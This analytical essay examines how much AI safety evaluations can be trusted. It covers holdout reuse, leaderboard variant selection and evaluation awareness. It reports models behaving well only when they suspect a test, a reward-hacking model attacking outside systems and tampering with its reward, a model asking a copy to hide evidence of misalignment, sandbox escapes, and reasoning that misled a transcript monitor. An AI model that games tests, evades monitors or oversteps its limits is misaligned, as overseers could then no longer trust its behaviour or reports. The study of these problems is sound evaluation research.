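Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly this can go with data that contain nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, and gave each record 10,000 random attributes and one of two equally likely labels, chosen at random. No method can predict such labels more than half the time. An analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training records and kept only those that correlated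 in the same direction in the held-out records. The analyst then predicted each label by a vote of the 500 attributes with the strongest correlations.

The resulting predictor was right more than 63% of the time on both sets of records, but only half the time on new ones. Purely by luck, each of the 500 attributes the analyst kept matched the held-out labels slightly better than chance, and these small advantages added up when the attributes were combined. The check on held-out data, which looked like a precaution, let the held-out labels influence the predictor.

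How bad this can get depends on how much information each result reveals. On a test with 2,000 items, a standard bound puts the chance that the observed failure rate is off by more than five percentage points at below 0.01% for one variant chosen in advance. For twenty variants chosen in advance, the chance that any of them is that far off is at most twenty times as large, which is still under 0.2%.

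If the developer instead designs an eleventh variant after seeing ten results, different results could have led to a different variant, and the bound has to cover every variant that could have resulted. Ten pass-or-fail results can come out in 1,024 ways, which raises the bound for the eleventh variant to about 9%. With ten exact scores, the number of possible outcomes has more than thirty digits, and the bound gives no assurance. These are worst cases, but they show why a pass or fail is safer to reuse than a precise score. A developer who reads the transcripts learns far more than from either kind of result.

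A developer who learns only whether each variant passed or failed, and stops at the first pass, is in a much better position. Before each new attempt, every earlier variant has failed, so there is only one possible set of results and it can lead to only one next variant. The sequence is therefore equivalent to a list fixed in advance.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse held-out data by having a program control the analyst's access to them. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and the program checks whether the held-out data give nearly the same result. If they do, the program reports only that the two are close. If they don't, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added, and it stops responding after a set number of these corrections. In the coin-toss experiment, this method prevented the false 63% result.

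Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar safeguard for machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their program publishes a team's new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't learn from small fluctuations.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack that needs no skill. A contestant submits many sets of random guesses at yes-or-no labels, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Blum and Hardt used 12,000 labels and based the public scores on 4,000 of them. On an ordinary leaderboard, the final entry scored much better than chance, but it did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Under the Ladder, the attack gained very little. Each new best score makes the next improvement harder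 to reach by luck, so the Ladder releases few new scores. In the worst case, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies an ordinary leaderboard's error by about 10 and the Ladder's by about 1.4.

Reuse often does less harm than these attacks suggest. Blum and Hardt also examined a real contest on the competition website Kaggle, in which 200 teams made more than 1,700 valid submissions. They found little overfitting. The leading entries did slightly better on the private data than on the public data, and the differences were within ordinary chance. They attribute this to contestants unknowingly following the Ladder when they check only whether a new entry clearly beats their last one. By the same reasoning, a test that a safety team uses only to catch large regressions may stay reliable after many uses.

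All these guarantees concern further items of the same kind as those in the test, and none of them extends to ordinary use.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented dispute about undisclosed variants concerns capability rankings, not safety tests. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from different AI models and vote for their favorite, and its leaderboard converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that some companies had tested many unnamed variants on the site and made public only the one they preferred.

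*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's 27 all came shortly before it released Llama 4. Counting those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, Meta's total was 43. A later version of the paper's abstract says one provider tested 27 private variants before making one public, and that the public one entered in second place.

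The researchers also tried the practice themselves, with models from the company Cohere. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different candidates for the final version of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the copies can only be luck, but the gap between the candidates may partly reflect a real difference in quality. The researchers simulated the gain from private testing as well, but reported inconsistent results. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while the summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10.

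Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gains reflected a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It also said that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

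Arena is right about fresh votes. If enough of them arrive after the company has chosen a variant, they correct its rating in the same way that a fresh test corrects the 2.4% score. Arena therefore said that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the rating provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The overlapping margins are weaker support for Arena's case, because a company that picks the higher of two ratings benefits from chance differences as well as real ones.

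Fresh votes also can't show how the other variants did. Arena first responded publicly that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that this skips the most interesting problem, since the hidden scores would help people judge how good a company is at building models. In the easy-or-hard example, the hidden results determine whether the figure is 86% or 8%.

The problem is worse for most safety tests than for the leaderboard. Votes that arrive after release can correct for the luck that helped a model get chosen, but a developer typically runs a fixed set of safety scenarios before release and publishes that result. The luck then goes uncorrected unless someone runs new scenarios on the chosen model.

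### What to count

Counting only finished models will usually give too low a number. Dwork and colleagues list several ways people reuse held-out data without thinking of it as another test, including tuning settings, checking whether to stop training, and deciding what to do next. For a safety score, a useful rule is to count every variant that could have become the published result, or whose result helped decide which one was published.

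A snapshot counts as a variant if the developer tested it and could have stopped training there. Twenty snapshots saved close together may behave almost identically, so they inflate the best score less than twenty separate training runs would. Mixtures of training data also count, even if the developer tried them only on a small model it never meant to release, because it then uses the mixture it chose to train the large model.

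Prompts and scoring rules are easier to miss, because changing them leaves the model untouched. A developer might test a snapshot under several sets of background instructions, or decide after seeing the transcripts that a half-finished attempt at sabotage doesn't count as a failure. Suppose it tests ten snapshots with three prompts and two scoring rules, which gives sixty scores, and every combination has a true failure rate of 5%. On a 200-item test, the lowest score would average somewhere between 1.8%, if all sixty were independent, and 2.8%, if the prompts and rules made no difference and there were really only ten. If the developer also reports the score from a favourable prompt but releases the product with a different one, the score is for a system that nobody will use.

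Abandoned runs need the most care, because they rarely appear in a report about the model that replaced them. A run that crashed before anyone tested it is no evidence about alignment. A run that the developer dropped because of its safety results should be counted as a failed variant. If the developer tested a run for safety but dropped it for poor coding performance, its safety result, good or bad, is still evidence about how often the recipe works. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after its safety tests, is an unusually public example of an abandoned run. Anyone judging GPT-6.2 should count Astra as an earlier failure, and give it more weight if the two share a base model.

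## Passing for the wrong reason without training on the test

A misaligned model may pass a test because of what it learned elsewhere, even if the developer kept the test out of the training data, ignored its results when choosing a model, and published the first score. Training on other tasks can teach a model what a test looks like, or produce good behaviour that appears only in settings like those in training. It can also remove the careless remarks and clumsy lies that testers rely on to notice a problem.

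Many of Anthropic's training tasks, for example, take place in simulated websites and applications. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) suggests that Claude models may therefore lean towards concluding they are in a simulation when they are unsure.

Suppose, in the standard example, that half of the misaligned models learn to recognise tests this way and always behave well during them. The other half still pass 10% of the time, so 55% of misaligned models now pass. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.6, and a pass raises the probability of alignment from 10% to only 15%. Checking for leaked items, selection pressure and discarded variants would not reveal the problem.

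*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a test can't distinguish between the two possibilities nostalgebraist raised, a model that deliberately behaves well in tests and one that has merely overfitted to them. Either model can behave differently in tests without identifying them with certainty, because any consistent difference in how the prompts are built is enough. Telling the two models apart requires changing the conditions, looking inside the model or watching it in use.

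### Turning down a model's suspicion

In 58% of Apollo Research's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 unambiguously remarked that it was being tested, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo also noticed that Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes more honest in runs where its reasoning showed strong suspicion. Anthropic tried to find out how the model would behave if it were less suspicious.

A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can find directions in it that correspond to ideas, such as content being fake. Steering means adding or subtracting one of these directions while the model works, which strengthens or weakens the idea. Anthropic subtracted directions linked to recognising tests while Sonnet 4.5 worked through 100 generated honeypots. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Subtracting any one of the directions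 made such remarks significantly rarer. The model then misbehaved 0–5% of the time for most directions, and 8–9% for the direction with the highest rate.

Zero failures on 100 prompts would normally put the true failure rate below 3% with about 95% confidence. The steered results suggest this limit may not hold when the model is less suspicious. The 8–9% rate is the highest of many results, so luck may have inflated it somewhat, just as luck lowers the best failure rate among many variants. But general damage from steering probably doesn't explain it, because steering in ten random directions at the same strength produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of its directions also carried information about ethics, or that steering had weakened the model's reasoning.

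Even at its worst, the steered model did slightly better than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts. The gap was much wider on 50 research-sabotage prompts, where steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's was over 40%. On financial-crime scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, with or without steering. These comparisons put the newer model at a disadvantage, because Sonnet 4 was not steered and it too may have behaved better when it recognised a test.

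The effect was larger in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 with some directions subtracted. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests probably explained part of the improvement during training, and that the model had also improved in ways that didn't depend on it. That seems right, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

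Steering may also have left much of the recognition in place. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a special marker far more often when the prompt suggests a test. Adding a line that said the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset. Steering the model's internal state reduced the rate less. If ordinary models respond similarly, Anthropic's 8–9% could be too low. But a deliberately trained marker may respond to such wording more readily than an ordinary model's recognition of a test would.

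### Less deception or better recognition

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to reduce scheming. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written principles against covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task, and trained the models to reason about these principles before acting. On a broad set of tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

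The models' reasoning often mentioned that they were in an alignment test. The researchers found causal evidence that recognising the test reduced covert behaviour and that not recognising it increased covert behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that recognition explained part of the fall in such behaviour. The training also failed to eliminate misbehaviour in models with a planted hidden goal.

The study is evidence that such training changes behaviour beyond the situations it covers, and a reader needs that evidence before raising the base rate. But a reader can't attribute the whole thirtyfold fall to a change in disposition. The 0.4% is also an average over many situations, and the remaining failures may be concentrated in a few of them.

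### Fewer remarks about tests

Counting how often a model's outputs identify the situation as a test is only a rough guide to how often the model recognises one. The UK AI Security Institute compared these rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and two earlier models, and Anthropic published the results in the Opus 4.6 system card.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
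| Correctly picks the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests but mentioned them less, so the first row alone makes the problem look nearly gone. Anthropic's own investigation also found that the model often recognised tests without saying so. Discarding the runs in which a model voices suspicion therefore doesn't remove all the runs in which it was suspicious.

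Apollo Research tested two early versions of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1. That may be slightly too strict. An early Claude Opus 4 had schemed openly in Apollo's tests, so finding nothing similar is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 doesn't scheme that openly. Apollo was still right not to present its brief testing as a clean result. The institute found remarks about being tested in only 2.3% of conversations, so their frequency evidently depends on the tests as well as the model.

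The institute described its methods in a longer study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and was given chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the results might lead to the model's replacement, and whether the model worked alone. An AI grader flagged some runs as attempted sabotage, but people checked a sample of those runs and found that every one in the sample was a false alarm.

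To find out what made the tests recognizable, the researchers took real coding sessions from their own institute and had a simulator recreate the same tasks. The models could barely tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real sessions did, so much of the suspicion probably came from the task itself rather than the simulated surroundings.

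Souly and colleagues argue that when a task makes a model suspect it is being tested, the suspicion does less harm if the model will meet the same tasks in real use, because it will be equally suspicious there. This argument works for ordinary coding but is less helpful for rare, high-stakes chances to do damage. A model that treats every such chance as a test will behave well until it gets convincing evidence that one is real.

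Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, down from 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates depend on which attempts the researchers count, because the AI running the test can rewind a conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try another approach. Counting only the last attempt selects for conversations in which the model showed no suspicion, so the researchers also measured how often it showed suspicion on any attempt. They consider the clean result initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage safety research, but add that a misaligned model might wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

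A model can recognise a test without scheming. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b with directions related to flattery and others related to scheming. Both increased its recognition of tests by a similar amount, and training the model to be more flattering also increased it. Some models may therefore look for signs of a test because they have learned to give researchers what they seem to want. Such a model's score may still not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use, but the reader has less reason to suspect a long-term plan.

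Reading recognition from a model's internal state doesn't avoid the problem either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that these readings may detect the prompt's format instead, and a recommendation to combine several kinds of measurement.

### A model that misbehaved for graders

Anthropic's clearest demonstration of a model behaving well only in certain settings came from training that had nothing to do with safety tests. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew a model could cheat on. They wanted to know what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

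The model learned to cheat on those tasks, and its behaviour also became worse elsewhere. In simulations based on recent security incidents, it attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice when that would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning focused heavily on getting a high score.

Where there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, and they write that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything is wrong. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Hacker-Opus did no worse than regular Opus on alignment tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. But when Anthropic told it that a grader would score the answer and made the grader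 visible, it complied with harmful requests that it normally refused.

Anthropic reports that in one of the simulations, Hacker-Opus carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error range about 26% to 52%), while none of eight regular Claude models ever did. The snapshot the researchers started from never made an unauthorised attack either, which suggests that the cheating caused the change.

A score's value as evidence depends heavily on the setting. If Hacker-Opus is indistinguishable from an aligned model when no grader is present, any number of clean runs in that setting leaves the probability of alignment at 10%. With a grader present, it would have less than a 1% chance of completing ten independent runs of this simulation without an attack. Ten clean runs would then have a likelihood ratio of about 119 and raise the probability of alignment to 93%, or to 69% if Hacker-Opus's true attack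 rate is at the bottom of the error range. This calculation assumes that every misaligned model behaves like Hacker-Opus, which is unlikely. The researchers also chose its training tasks to encourage cheating.

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* found a related effect by steering a model towards the idea of an automated grader and away from a human one. The model behaved worse in two of three scenarios where an AI agent can choose a harmful action, and slightly better in the third.

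Sonnet 4.5 tended to behave better when it suspected it was being tested, while Hacker-Opus behaved worse when it expected to be graded. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both possibilities. A model is reward-seeking if it forms an idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards. Such a model could behave perfectly in a safety test, where good behaviour clearly earns the reward, and cheat in a coding test where only the final answer seems to matter. Testers looking for this problem should therefore include tasks in which misbehaving appears to earn a higher score.

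### When a cleaner record is more worrying

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. OpenAI also shared incidents from its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR found this partly reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, for closely monitoring internal use of the model and for sharing what it found. METR said it could become more concerned if a later model showed far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

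OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The following example tests whether the argument makes every result bad news, as it may seem to. Suppose a reader thinks a successor to such a model has a 30% chance of being aligned, a 60% chance of being openly misaligned and a 10% chance of being misaligned and good at concealing it. Suppose also that 90% of aligned models, 10% of openly misaligned ones and 95% of concealing ones would produce a clean record.

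| | Aligned | Openly misaligned | Concealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the record | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After a clean record | 64% | 14% | 22% |
| After a clean record, if testers catch 90% of concealing models | 79% | 18% | 3% |

The clean record more than doubles both the probability that the model is aligned and the probability that it is concealing something. A reader who thinks open misbehaviour is manageable but concealed misbehaviour could be catastrophic can therefore worry more about the second model while thinking it more likely to be aligned. METR's statement is consistent because it was about catastrophic misalignment.

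The training history could change this. If the developer had penalised the model whenever its written reasoning looked suspicious, the reader might start with a 10% chance that the model is aligned and a 30% chance that it is concealing something. A clean record would then raise these to 21% and 66%. The 21% is below the original 30% estimate of alignment because of the penalties, but the clean record still raises the estimate from 10%.

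The same test can't lower the probability that a model is aligned both when the model passes and when it fails. If a clean record lowers that probability, as in the earlier example of a developer who rewards models for reporting few mistakes, then visible problems must raise it. Someone who takes visible misbehaviour as proof of misalignment and its absence as proof of concealment learns nothing from the test and should stay with the base rate.

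METR avoids this problem because visible misbehaviour made it more confident that OpenAI could detect problems, which is a separate question from whether GPT-5.6 Sol was aligned. But its argument still needs some possible result that would be reassuring, such as the one in the last row of the table. If testers plant concealed faults in copies of the model and the developer's monitors catch nine in ten, the same clean record reduces the chance of concealment from 10% to 3%. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so 3% may be too low.

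A decline in bad signs is also more reassuring if the developer can point to its cause, such as the removal of flawed training tasks, and if behaviour in ordinary use improves by a similar amount. If every bad sign disappeared just after the developer began training against a monitor, the result would deserve much less trust. METR says that pre-release testing alone can't rule out better evasion, because checking for it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

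### What Anthropic's audits missed

Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents allow a direct comparison between pre-release tests and later behaviour. In four incidents, Claude models working on security exercises gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. They had found milder forms of the same two problems, the model's willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task and its habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue. But Anthropic had never tested the model on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The incidents also involved 10 to 34 hours of work per run, and Anthropic is now extending its tests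 to runs with thousands of steps.

Anthropic then built simulations to reproduce the behaviour. The table shows how often some of the models took a severely harmful action during a security exercise, tried to leave their restricted environment during other technical work, or carried out the attack from the Hacker-Opus comparison.

| Model | Security exercise | Leaving the environment | Hacker-Opus attack |
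|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A reader who saw only the last column would have no reason to worry about Mythos 5, the model in the incident that concerned Anthropic most. A reader who saw only the second would think Mythos 5.1 nearly perfect, although it took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other released models in every replication, but in its own chart, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the environment at a higher rate than Mythos 5.

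Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates in the security exercise literally. The AI running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in real use. Anthropic also has reservations about how precisely the simulations rank its models, because the results depend on how the automated auditor works. In any case, the difference between 31% and 33% could easily be due to chance.

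The models took severely harmful actions only when they described the situation as fake in some way, and it was fake. A simulation may therefore overstate the danger of these models, whereas evaluation awareness usually makes test results too reassuring. But the incident with Mythos 5 suggests that readers shouldn't simply excuse the behaviour. That model repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, but later said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

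The model's explanations also misled an automated monitor that reviewed transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A monitoring record can therefore look clean because the model gave an acceptable explanation for its actions.

Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release. The first included a few early training tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, and the second left them out. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Staff found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing those tasks was a mistake. Their removal probably made the model more misaligned than later ones, but the difference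 in test scores was too small to stop the release.

Newer models also did better on a test that Anthropic built after the incidents to measure how readily a model explains away inconvenient evidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Anthropic was not tracking this behaviour closely when it trained the newer models, so the improvement is unlikely to come from optimizing for the score. But Anthropic chose the test scenarios because they brought out the behaviour in Mythos 5 and other released models, so the test may miss weaknesses specific to the newer ones.

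The three simulations of the incidents are now a standard part of Anthropic's pre-release testing. The next model's results on them may influence decisions about training and release, so a lower failure rate will be weaker evidence than it would have been the first time.

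## Reading a published system card step by step

The system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, is more than 190 pages long, and its main alignment result takes up one sentence of the executive summary. Anthropic calls Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit" and adds that it beat Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of alignment evaluations. Many readers will see only that sentence and perhaps the short introduction after it. Information missing from those pages may still be elsewhere in the card. The alignment assessment starts on page 78, and its section titles show where to look for most of the answers.

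### The claim

The sentence gives a ranking but no score. If the audit graded misbehaviour from 1 (best) to 10, Anthropic could have written it about a model that scored 1.5 when the previous best was 3, or about one that scored 1.50 when the previous best was 1.52. The first result would be much stronger evidence, so leaving out the score could hide either a higher or a lower likelihood ratio. Readers who want the size of the lead can check the audit's section, which starts on page 87 and treats misleading users separately from cooperating with misuse.

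The ranking also covers less than "most aligned" suggests. In the same paragraph, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases of Opus 5 confidently giving an answer it was unsure of. The model made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. These admissions make the paragraph more believable, and they show that a model can score best in the audit while becoming less honest in some ways.

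Anthropic's risk rating for Opus 5 rests on a different argument, a comparison with Claude Fable 5. The company had already rated Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it gave Opus 5 the same rating because Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. Any mistake about Fable 5 therefore carries over to Opus 5. On 1 September, in the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. In terms of Bayes' rule, Anthropic had lowered its base rate for safe models, while Opus 5's audit score was the same as it had been 39 days earlier.

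### The testers

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its results are in a separate section starting on page 103, but the summary of the alignment assessment doesn't mention them. In-house testing tends to lower the likelihood ratio, because people who overlooked a problem in training may overlook it again when they design the test.

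An outside critic took this worry further in a critique of the card for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had published in May. The critic found the card unusually thorough and honest about its limits, but objected that the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they judged, so their agreement might only reflect shared assumptions. The critic also argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness. The critic's point was that some of the verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

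All three objections concern the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the share of misaligned models that pass. The objection about shared assumptions matters most when a grader judges whether an answer was misleading, and least when it checks whether the model opened a particular file. People can check a grader by reading some of the transcripts themselves. Souly and colleagues checked a sample of the runs their grader had flagged as sabotage and found only false alarms. To find sabotage the grader missed, they would have to read runs it had passed.

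Later evidence supports the objection about written reasoning. Mythos 5's written explanations misled the monitor that reviewed its transcripts, which is a worse problem than the critic described. We can't tell from the critique or that result how many misaligned models would pass the whole assessment, so they justify a lower ratio, but we don't know how much lower.

### Exposure and selection pressure

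In the introduction, Anthropic describes the training data in general terms, as public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It doesn't say there whether any of the synthetic data resembled the audit's scenarios. The natural place to check is the "Training data review" section, just before the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues stated that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had trained on look-alike honeypots, but they published that in May 2026, before Opus 5 came out, so it doesn't cover this model. Opus 5's knowledge cutoff is also May 2026, so its web data could include about a year of public discussion of the blackmail test. Until a reader knows more, the missing information is a reason to use a lower ratio than for an untouched test.

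The summary shows that Claude's constitution guided both the training and the grading. Anthropic aimed the later stages of training at the constitution's values, then highlighted adherence to it as an area where Opus 5 scored particularly high. This overlap isn't improper, since a developer should test whether its training worked. But a model that had only learned what Anthropic hopes to see would also do well, so this score is weaker evidence than an equally good result on a measure that played no part in training.

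On selection, Anthropic says it generally tests several snapshots for dangerous capabilities during training and bases its decision on both the release candidate and the trend. It doesn't say there what it did when a snapshot scored badly on the behavioural audit. Anthropic has compared models on such audits since at least 2025, so the results have probably influenced its training methods, which again favours a lower ratio. The pressure to score well can't have decided every release, though, because Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 that did slightly worse on alignment tests.

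### Variants, snapshots and safeguards

The introduction states that every result comes from the final snapshot unless the card specifies otherwise. This helps the reader because it means Anthropic can't be quoting a better score from an earlier snapshot without saying so. The rule doesn't reveal how many other candidates there were or how they performed, and those results could move the estimate either way, as in the easy-or-hard example.

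By the same rule, the tested model includes its safeguards, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about the model's disposition. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 does if it is about biology. A test run with those filters on could end up grading another model's reply. The score would be accurate for the product but might make the underlying model look safer than it is. The Opus 5 card has a section on how "fallback behavior" affected the audit, which is worth reading before using the score to judge the model's own disposition.

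### Evaluation awareness

The summary gives no figure for how often Opus 5 recognised the audit as a test. Two later sections discuss the assessment's reliability, and one of them covers analyses of the model's internal workings. A reader who stops at the summary should assume a lower ratio than the headline suggests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published a month after the card, lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

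Anthropic handled the same problem differently in its card for Claude Haiku 4.5, choosing not to report full honeypot results because the model recognised the scenarios. The model had also been trained on similar honeypots, as Kutasov and colleagues later disclosed. For both reasons, a near-zero failure rate would have been poor evidence. For Sonnet 4.5, which had the same kind of training, Anthropic published the near-zero figure with a warning, though readers are likely to remember only the figure.

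Leaving out a weak result is harmless if the developer would have done so whatever the result was, but less so if a bad result might have been left out the same way. Blackmail by a model that has recognised a honeypot is strong evidence against the model, because recognising the test should have made it easy to pass. The reason Anthropic gave for Haiku 4.5 would therefore justify withholding a clean score, but not failures.

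### Held-out results

Anthropic doesn't identify any result in the summary as held out, though the monitoring of unstaged internal use comes fairly close to being so. Anthropic reports that the rare violations it caught were attempts to finish the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal. It also reports finding no deliberate underperformance, malicious action or evasion of oversight. The rate of violations was comparable to Mythos 5's.

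The two models' similar monitoring records, which seemed reassuring in July, did not predict how differently they would behave in the later simulations of security exercises, where the rate of severely harmful actions was 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% for Opus 5. The monitoring is good evidence about ordinary work inside Anthropic, but weak evidence about how models behave under pressure that such work rarely produces.

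The simulations probably had no influence on Opus 5's training, so for that model they are closer to a held-out test than the audit is. Opus 5 also did much worse in them. If "aligned" means that a model won't take severely harmful actions to finish a task, 31% counts heavily against Opus 5, even allowing for the fact that it described the situation as fake. The audit can still support a narrower claim.

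### An illustrative range for Opus 5

The *Risk Report* usefully distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. Anthropic considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely, and gives four supporting claims. Three concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the particular training the models had, so they belong in the base rate. The fourth relies on the alignment assessment, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio.

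Anthropic expresses the first three claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". A sympathetic reader might turn them into a base rate of 80%, where "aligned" means only that the model is free of severe, pervasive misalignment. A sceptic might keep the 10% base rate from the standard example.

To estimate the ratio, suppose that 90% of aligned models would come top in the audit, as would 90% of misaligned models that look good under test and 10% of other misaligned models. If a fifth of misaligned models look good under test, 26% of all misaligned models come top, and the ratio is 90% to 26%, or about 3.5. If four-fifths look good under test, 74% come top and the ratio is about 1.2. The range is wide because exposure, selection and recognition all affect how many misaligned models look good under test.

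| Base rate | After the claim, ratio 1.2 | After the claim, ratio 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 28% |
| 80% | 83% | 93% |

These figures illustrate the method and aren't an estimate for Opus 5. They do show that the two readers disagree largely because they started from different positions. Even with the more generous ratio, the sceptic ends far below where the sympathetic reader started, so arguing about the audit alone won't lead them to agree.

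### A newer score with a number attached

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one model, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. One safety result is easier to interpret than a ranking. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox.

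| Model | Scenarios in which it did so |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |

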